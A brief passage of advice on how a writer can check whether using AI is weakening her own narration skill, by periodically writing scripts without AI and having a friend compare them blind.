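She can also check her skill by writing a short narration without AI every few months and keeping it. One bad script doesn't show that she is getting worse, because the subject may have been dull or the week busy. If a friend who doesn't know when each script was written thinks three in a row are worse than last year's, she should write more of them herself.
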